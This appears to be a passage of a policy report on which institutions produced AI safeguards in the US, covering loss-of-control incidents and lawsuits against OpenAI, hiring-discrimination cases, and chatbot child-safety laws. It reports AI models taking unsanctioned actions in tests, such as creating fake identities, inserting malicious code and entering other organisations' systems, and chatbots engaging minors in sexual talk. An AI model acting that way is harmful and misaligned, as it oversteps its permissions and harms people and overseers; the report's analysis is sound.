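Outside evaluators supplied much of the evidence about misbehaving models, but it is harder to find a safeguard that resulted from their work. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The findings make it less likely that the July attack was due only to one company's mistakes, but Axios doesn't link them to any particular change at either company.

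METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident independently of OpenAI and published their report on August 26. OpenAI had announced its new monitoring and isolation measures eight days earlier, so the published report can't have prompted them. The investigators might have influenced the company privately, but there is no public evidence that they did. Their report gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that didn't come from OpenAI.

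Other outsiders don't need a developer's permission to study AI systems. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studies conversations with AI systems that users have shared publicly. Bollinger and colleagues report that it has documented hundreds of incidents in which AI systems behaved in worrying ways. They propose an international body, independent of AI companies, to do similar monitoring. It could warn the public about models already in use, but it would see little of what happens during training, because much of the most revealing evidence is in companies' private records.

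A September promise could give evaluators better access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. These announcements don't show that any evaluator has started work, so this report counts the pledges as proposed safeguards.

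If the companies keep their promises, they will produce this safeguard. That would change if a law required embedded evaluators or gave them the power to stop a training run.

### Federal inquiries and promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. An official confirmed it to Reuters on September 30, though Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry alone doesn't require a company to make its models safer, but the FTC is an established regulator, so any order it won against a developer could be a counterexample to the catastrophic-risk statement.

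The White House Accord of September 29 is more specific. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing. A company that appoints an auditor under the accord will have produced that safeguard itself, though the White House will have supplied some of the pressure and perhaps the idea.

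### What the states asked courts to order

States have filed three sets of lawsuits that seek limits on how OpenAI develops AI, and two of the sets are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users. The table lists the main legal theories, the limits requested and the latest reported stage for each set.

| Plaintiff and filing date (2026) | Main legal theories | Limits sought on AI development | Latest reported stage |
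|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Deceptive practices, negligence, defective product, fraud, public nuisance | No new models without independent guardrails | Request for a temporary order, reported September 28 |
| Eight states, October 14 | Deceptive practices, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI shows they are aligned with human values | Pending in mid-November |
| California, November 16 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Court-ordered changes to development and testing | Pending in mid-November, with no ruling |

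Florida's case began before the Hugging Face attack. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks, and wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reports that four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices and two fall under product liability law. One of the product claims relies on strict liability, so Florida would have to prove that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, but not that OpenAI meant to cause harm.

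Florida's case began with claims about a consumer product. The state then asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Of the requests in these cases, this one could produce a safeguard against loss of control soonest, because the judge could grant it before a trial.

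The eight states that sued OpenAI in October, each in its own courts, were Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Most of their allegations concern harm to children and other users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them also want to restrict the development of self-improving models. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, OpenAI would first have to show that such models are aligned with human values, which is the condition listed in the table.

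No test can yet prove that a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about which values those should be. A judge who granted this request would have to choose a standard of proof or effectively ban the work. Still, classifying these suits as child safety cases based on their headlines would overlook a demand about catastrophic risk.

California's case is the only one of the three mainly about loss of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California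 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

IBTimes UK lists no separate claim under SB 53, the frontier statute. California could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an "unlawful" business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. It could be much higher if the court counts each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one, as a separate violation. An order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the penalty.

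OpenAI gave the figure of 80 incidents to investigators under legal pressure, and California made it public in its lawsuit. The figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI still hasn't answered some of its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times. The investigation has given the public a better idea of how often control fails, though no court has yet ordered a safeguard.

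### Whether legal pressure caused the pauses

On July 19, OpenAI began shutting down the test behind the attack, before the states asked it to act. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to stop internal tests that push models towards advanced cyberattacks until it showed it could run them responsibly. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026) also told OpenAI to keep its records and not to punish whistleblowers.

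The two-week training pause is harder to date. OpenAI announced it on August 18 but didn't say when it had begun. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it in the past tense. If the two weeks were already over, the pause had begun by August 4, at most a day after the letter, so the letter would have had almost no time to cause it. The attorneys general also hadn't asked OpenAI to pause training.

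Florida's request cannot explain the September pause, which came too early. OpenAI had announced the pause by September 25, three days before the press reported the request. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out on the same day as news of the request. But if internal tests led OpenAI to shelve the model, the company probably had reason to do so before that day. The eight states and California sued even later.

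The dates are good evidence that no particular court filing caused the pauses, but fear of future lawsuits may still have contributed. Florida had already sued by July. The attorneys general promised "decisive action" in their August letter, which was signed by six of the eight states that sued in October. By then OpenAI faced around 80 injury and state lawsuits, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). A company that expects to go to court has a reason to fix problems quickly, so it can tell a judge that it acted responsibly.

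OpenAI attributes the August measures to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Someone familiar with the matter also told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about building more powerful models safely. Neither account mentions lawsuits, but that is only weak evidence that they played no part, since a company has little to gain by saying it acted out of fear of being sued.

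OpenAI produced its pauses, whatever the reason for them, because it chose to start them and was free to end them. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, according to *Path to Astra*, and didn't need a judge's permission.

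## Case history: discrimination in hiring and employment

Job applicants who suspect that a program rejected them because of their race or age can complain to a federal agency and sue under laws from the 1960s. If courts and established regulators produced most of the safeguards against any present harm, it was probably discrimination in hiring.

### The law before AI

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination in hiring. *Disparate treatment* is intentional, as when an employer rejects everyone over 55. *Disparate impact* occurs, with or without intent, when a practice that looks neutral, such as a test, excludes one group much more than another and the employer can't justify it.

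The Supreme Court first accepted the disparate impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Paretti (2025) explains in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* that the company reserved its best-paid departments for people with a high school diploma or passing scores on certain tests, requirements that white employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet. Congress wrote the theory into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The theory applies well to AI because a program that learns from past hiring records can repeat an old bias without anyone intending it.

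The usual measure is the *adverse impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a program advances 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The program would need to advance 40 women to reach 0.8.

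A gap this large, with this many applicants, would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the program treated men and women alike. A woman who sues must still identify the practice that caused the gap. The employer can then defend the program by proving it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, she can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective method with less impact on women. So a ratio of 0.6 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, let alone that anyone meant to exclude women.

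A ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear the employer either. Under the guidelines published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap can still count against the employer if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it rests on few people. Advancing 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men also gives a ratio of 0.6, but with so few people the difference could easily be luck.

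The guidelines have two limits that matter for AI. Agencies usually look at the whole hiring process first, so they may not act against a biased screening program if later interviews offset the bias. The guidelines also cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age or disability, and the two best-known American cases about hiring software are largely about age.

### iTutorGroup

The EEOC brought the first of these cases in 2022 against iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The agency accused the company of programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to HR Dive, one applicant was rejected immediately, applied again about a day later with a more recent birth date but otherwise the same information, and got an interview offer.

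iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants, roughly $1,800 each. The settlement also prohibits the company from asking for birth dates and requires anti-discrimination training and at least five years of monitoring. The company had already stopped hiring in the United States (EEOC, 2023), so most of these rules will protect applicants only if it starts again.

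It is also doubtful that this was an AI case. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint never mentioned AI or machine learning, only software that asked for a date of birth and applied an age limit. The settlement shows that old law applies to automated rejections, but not how a regulator would prove bias in a model whose reasons nobody can read.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (*Mobley v. Workday*). According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), he says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours.

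Workday replied that it only sells software and that its customers do the hiring. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency but could count as an employer for the purposes of the case, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports. She reasoned that employers may have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their agent. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The ruling didn't find that Workday's tools were biased, but it let applicants pursue one vendor instead of suing each employer separately, and it gave other vendors a reason to check their products.

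In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a collective. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that Lin considered the alleged use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them a common policy. Her ruling let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 joined.

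Workday lost most of the arguments that followed in 2026. It argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that position, according to HR Dive. Lin let the claims continue and in July refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also kept most of the claims under California law, even for people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) explains.

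In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

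The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A biased tool could change how often older people succeed without changing the kinds of results they report. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages, so their expert didn't analyse age. This is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because nobody can calculate selection rates for older and younger applicants without knowing their ages.

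Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. The case has put pressure on vendors, but after more than three years it has not yet produced a safeguard, and no court has ordered Workday to change its software.

In January 2026, two job applicants used a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, to sue Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company. They argue that its scores are a kind of consumer report, so applicants should be able to see them and correct mistakes. Under this theory, they don't need to prove that the tool treats groups differently. If the suit succeeds, applicants would learn more about how employers rank them, though employers could still make biased decisions using accurate reports.

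### The federal retreat

While private plaintiffs relied more on disparate impact, the federal government abandoned it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the theory. The EEOC planned to close almost all complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of that September, according to an internal memo described in The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. The people who had complained could still sue on their own, but without the agency's investigators.

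In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, arguing that they pushed employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. This is the executive branch's opinion, not a court ruling. In October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the parts of the 1978 guidelines that explain how to identify adverse impact and justify a test. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) notes that withdrawing the guidelines wouldn't abolish liability, which comes from the Civil Rights Act itself.

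A separate proposal could do more damage to future cases by ending the guidelines' requirement to keep data that allows analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Without that data, an applicant with a valid legal right may be unable to calculate the ratio.

The retreat may also discourage employers from checking their own tools. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

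### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to require such testing through Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a result of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

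Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no duty under it.

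Unclear definitions and poor access to data also made audits harder, according to Groves and colleagues' interviews with 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems were, but they help explain why a legal duty to audit might produce so few useful reports.

Local Law 144 counts as a weak safeguard, though it is in force. City officials didn't look very hard for violations. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

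### Rules in Illinois, California and other states

Illinois amended its civil-rights law through HB 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a substitute for protected characteristics such as race. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for certain decisions. Unlike New York's law, it prohibits discriminatory effects themselves, so publishing an audit wouldn't be enough to comply. But it doesn't require employers to test their tools before using them.

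California's main rules came from a regulator, the state's Civil Rights Council, which used its powers under an older anti-discrimination law to write regulations on automated hiring systems. The regulations took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep relevant records for four years and make clear that a company that screens applicants for an employer can count as its agent. They also let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. Employers therefore have a reason to test their tools even though the regulations do not directly order it, because testing may give them a better defence.

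California's legislature has had less effect so far. In October 2025 the governor vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026, but any law passed that year would normally take effect in January 2027, too late to count here.

Other states have acted as the federal government withdrew. New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact that cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois will apply disparate impact to employment more broadly from June 2027, according to National Law Review. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills. That provision doesn't require anyone to improve a tool.

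### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as employment, education and health care. Organisations using these systems would have had to assess their effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked for changes because he thought it too complex. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. The European Union later delayed its own requirements for high-risk systems.

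On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argued that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says, which would violate free speech. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, objecting that the law made companies guard against unintended discrimination while exempting AI used to increase diversity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The court then suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general.

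Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records. Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

People will instead have a right to know when software materially influences an important decision about them. After a rejection, the employer will have 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong information and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

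Colorado's replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Colorado put neither version into force in two and a half years of lawmaking. A lawsuit helped stop a safeguard in this case, although courts usually appear in the present-harm statement as producers of safeguards.

### What companies did themselves

Some companies checked their tools without being ordered to. The Independent recounts that Amazon abandoned a program for reading résumés after finding that it favoured men for technical jobs. Dropping the biased program was a real safeguard. Workday says it rigorously tests its tools to make sure they don't harm protected groups, though it has an obvious interest in saying so during a lawsuit.

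Independent evidence is better but rare. The hiring-software company pymetrics let Wilson and colleagues examine its code and data for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They found that the company had correctly built a four-fifths test into its process for approving models. Pymetrics paid for the audit, which didn't track whom employers actually hired. Developers of general-purpose models also publish some bias tests, but testing a chatbot's answers can't show what happens after an employer connects the chatbot to a hiring system.

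### Who produced the protection

The table lists the main American safeguards aimed at automated hiring that were in force in late 2026. It leaves out general civil-rights laws, which predate modern AI.

| Safeguard | Producer |
|---|---|
| iTutorGroup settlement | Federal court and EEOC |
| California's rules on automated hiring | Established state regulator |
| New Jersey's rules on disparate impact | Established state regulator |
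| Illinois's 2019 law on AI video interviews | State legislature |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | City council |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | State legislature |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | State legislature |
| Vendors' own tests for bias | Software companies |

Courts and established regulators produced three of these eight safeguards, while legislatures and a city council produced four. By this count, the present-harm statement is false for hiring, because it requires courts and regulators to have produced more than half. The list is short and some rows are debatable, but merging the two Illinois laws and removing the vendors' tests would raise the courts' and regulators' share only to half. Removing iTutorGroup, whose software may not have been AI, would lower that share.

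The number of people each measure protects could change that judgment. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so one court order about its AI features might protect more applicants than New York's poorly enforced law. The new laws could also help future plaintiffs. Few people have sued over AI hiring tools, perhaps because many applicants don't know that employers use them, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Rules that require employers to tell applicants would give more people a chance to use the older laws.

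## Case history: children and chatbots

A child's conversations with a chatbot can leave a written record that helps the family sue, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Juliana Montoya, a 13-year-old, killed herself in November 2023. Investigators then found chat logs on her phone in which Character.AI chatbots had started sexual conversations with her, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). By September 2026, NPR had found at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots, many involving children.

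AI companies added protections for teenagers after the first of these suits. It is harder to tell whether the suits were the reason.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and didn't respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Google had rehired the founders but said Character.AI was a separate company.

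Character.AI argued that free speech law barred some of the families' claims. Courts rejected that argument, according to International Business Times UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The rulings let the cases continue and gave other families a reason to sue, but they didn't require Character.AI to change anything.

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. No jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. The defendants didn't disclose the settlement terms, so the public doesn't know whether the companies promised anything besides money.

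Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, including the one he used. The case was still pending in September 2026. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, and the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### What the companies changed

The table lists the main changes alongside the pressure the companies faced at the time.

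| Period | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit and a second one against Character.AI | Character.AI announces safety features for teenagers |
| 2025, up to September | The Raine lawsuit; concerns from California's attorney general; a Senate hearing | OpenAI announces a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |
| Autumn 2025 | Federal Trade Commission orders; a new California law | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 |
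| By January 2026 | All the pressure on OpenAI listed above | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT |

Neither company gave the lawsuits as its reason in the statements quoted in news reports. Character.AI said in 2024 that it was working with experts on teenagers' online safety, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*. When it ended open-ended chat for minors a year later, it referred to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology. Those questions could have come from the families' lawyers, regulators, journalists or parents. OpenAI said it takes safety seriously.

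To identify users under 18, Character.AI built a tool that looks for signs of age in their conversations and hired another company to check government IDs, as Wilkins reports in *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children*. The decision was expensive because teenagers made up a very large share of its users.

At the Senate hearing, Garcia testified that Character.AI had no way to alert an adult when a teenager was spending too much time with its chatbots. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told Congress that ChatGPT had gone from "homework helper" to "suicide coach", according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*. A Washington Examiner headline indicates that OpenAI had announced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers just before the hearing.

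The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it demand information from a company without accusing it of anything. According to an article on Mondaq, companies including Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI had to explain how they test chatbots for harm, protect children and support their claims that a product suits minors. A company without good answers had a reason to improve its product before replying. In a letter, 42 state attorneys general added to the pressure by warning that flattering and delusional chatbot answers might break consumer protection and children's privacy laws. Neither the letter nor the FTC's orders required a company to change a chatbot.

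### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

The best evidence that lawsuits mattered is the timing of Character.AI's first features for teenagers, which it announced in December 2024, within about two months of Garcia's suit. The Senate hearing, the FTC's orders and California's law all came the following year. But the company may have started work on the features before Garcia sued. It may also have been reacting to news coverage of Sewell's death, which would have damaged its reputation even without a lawsuit.

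The changes in 2025 are harder to explain because so many people were pressing the companies at once. OpenAI's announcement just before the hearing suggests it wanted something to show senators, but it was also facing the Raine lawsuit. The two boys' deaths led to lawsuits, testimony, news coverage and new bills, and a company reacting to any one of these would have appeared to be reacting to the others.

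Timing became even less useful for judging whether a lawsuit had prompted a safety feature as the lawsuits multiplied. At least 75 were filed in about two years, an average of roughly three a month, so almost any new safety feature would have come within a few weeks after a lawsuit.

Internal company documents would be better evidence. Emails might show, for example, whether Character.AI's executives discussed the cost of lawsuits when they decided to exclude minors. Wilkins suggests that the fear of exposing such records gave Character.AI and Google a good reason to settle. The Raine case could still reveal OpenAI's records. A comparison with similar companies that nobody had sued would also help. If they made the same changes, that would weaken the claim that lawsuits caused them.

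The lawsuits probably made the companies act sooner. Character.AI gave up a large part of its business, which companies rarely do without outside pressure, but the public record doesn't show how much of that pressure came from the courts.

### California's first law and the bill Newsom vetoed

California enacted SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots with specific protections for minors, on October 13, 2025. The state Senate had passed it 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, according to the office of its author, Senator Steve Padilla. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

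The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters and some voice assistants. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists what companies must do:

- Have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referring users who mention suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish its details.
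- Tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- Tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours.
- Take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- Warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
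- From July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation and ask for a court order. This lets families sue without having to fit a chatbot into older law on defective products.

The duties towards minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. This is a large loophole, because a company can avoid knowing by not asking users their age.

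A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it hours after signing another chatbot law. He argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely, according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. He also promised to work on a new bill for 2026.

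### SB 1119 and AB 2023

Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on the issue. OpenAI opposed it and proposed a rival measure, then the two agreed on a joint version. They dropped it after child safety groups and others argued that the legislature should write such rules instead. Legislators used the joint measure as a starting point for two similar bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023.

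AB 2023 passed the Assembly by 66 votes to 8 but never got a final vote in the Senate. On August 30, 2026, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). Padilla authored SB 1119, and AB 2023's two lead authors coauthored it, so the three had probably settled on one bill.

On September 10, Newsom signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

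The law closes SB 243's loophole by making companies either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that allow children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child will get no more than an hour per session and two hours a day, with notifications off and limits on what the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations. The chatbot's maker must also take reasonable steps to stop it from simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious.

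Legislators weakened some of the proposals. In early July, the bill required companies to notify a linked parent by default within 12 hours of finding a substantial risk of harm. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the requirement applies to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and the company can either notify the parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. The final text also requires independent audits every two years instead of every year, and the first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 2029. A coalition of trade associations had opposed the earlier version as too burdensome.

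Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties start that July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. Unless another provision delays that deletion, the three-hour reminders and the rule on sexual images will lapse in January, six months before their replacements begin.

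### Other states and Congress

Since 2025, legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Tulfo and Liu (2026) cite this count in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* and report that more than half of the states enacted at least one law. Some of those laws could be about hospitals or insurers rather than children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, puts the number of state chatbot safety bills at nearly 100.

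A law about chatbots may still protect few children. NPR reports that technology companies had a large part in drafting many state bills, and that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most popular chatbots.

New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and to have procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. A second law, signed on October 28, 2026, takes effect in January 2027. It bans 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors, including flattery and claims of a personal relationship. It doesn't define flattery, so companies and courts will have to distinguish it from ordinary friendliness.

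Congress has passed nothing comparable. The GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it by early December. The House passed its own package of online child safety measures in June. A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, setting up a dispute with the House, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any of these bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January.

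### Whether the protections work

Character.AI originally required users to be at least 13, which did little for the children in these cases. Sewell, for example, was 14. The company's later ban on open-ended chat for minors would have covered him if its age checks had identified him as a minor. A good test of those checks would measure how many minors they miss and how many adults they wrongly block.

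Many teenagers have found ways around Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, which is some reason for caution about age limits on chatbots. Chatbot companies may do better because they can look for clues to a user's age in long conversations. But a teenager excluded from Character.AI can switch to another chatbot, even if Character.AI's age check is perfect.

It's also unclear how well crisis referrals work. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who killed himself in October 2025, is suing Google over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline. If so, the referral didn't save him. But one death can't show how often referrals help, since people who call a hotline and recover rarely appear in court records.

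Parental controls work only if a parent knows about them and turns them on. Adam's mother, Maria Raine, said many parents hadn't understood the dangers when her son began using ChatGPT. Adam's Law addresses this with protective default settings, and requires companies to test by 2028 whether children and parents can find and use the controls. Reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, due from July 2027, could give outsiders better information about crisis responses.

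### Who produced the protections

The product changes count as the companies' own, even if lawsuits prompted them. Character.AI, for example, can let minors back into open-ended chat without a judge's permission, unless a binding agreement prevents it.

The table lists the main American safeguards described above that were in force in late 2026.

| Safeguard | Producer |
|---|---|
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, with age checks | Developer |
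| OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers | Developer |
| OpenAI's parental controls | Developer |
| California's SB 243 | State legislature |
| New York's first law on AI companions | State legislature |

Courts and established regulators produced none of the five safeguards, so the present-harm statement fails for children and chatbots. Adding other developers' protections would lengthen the list without supporting the statement. The undisclosed settlements might support it slightly. If one of them requires Character.AI to keep minors out, the court involved should get credit for that safeguard, one of the five.

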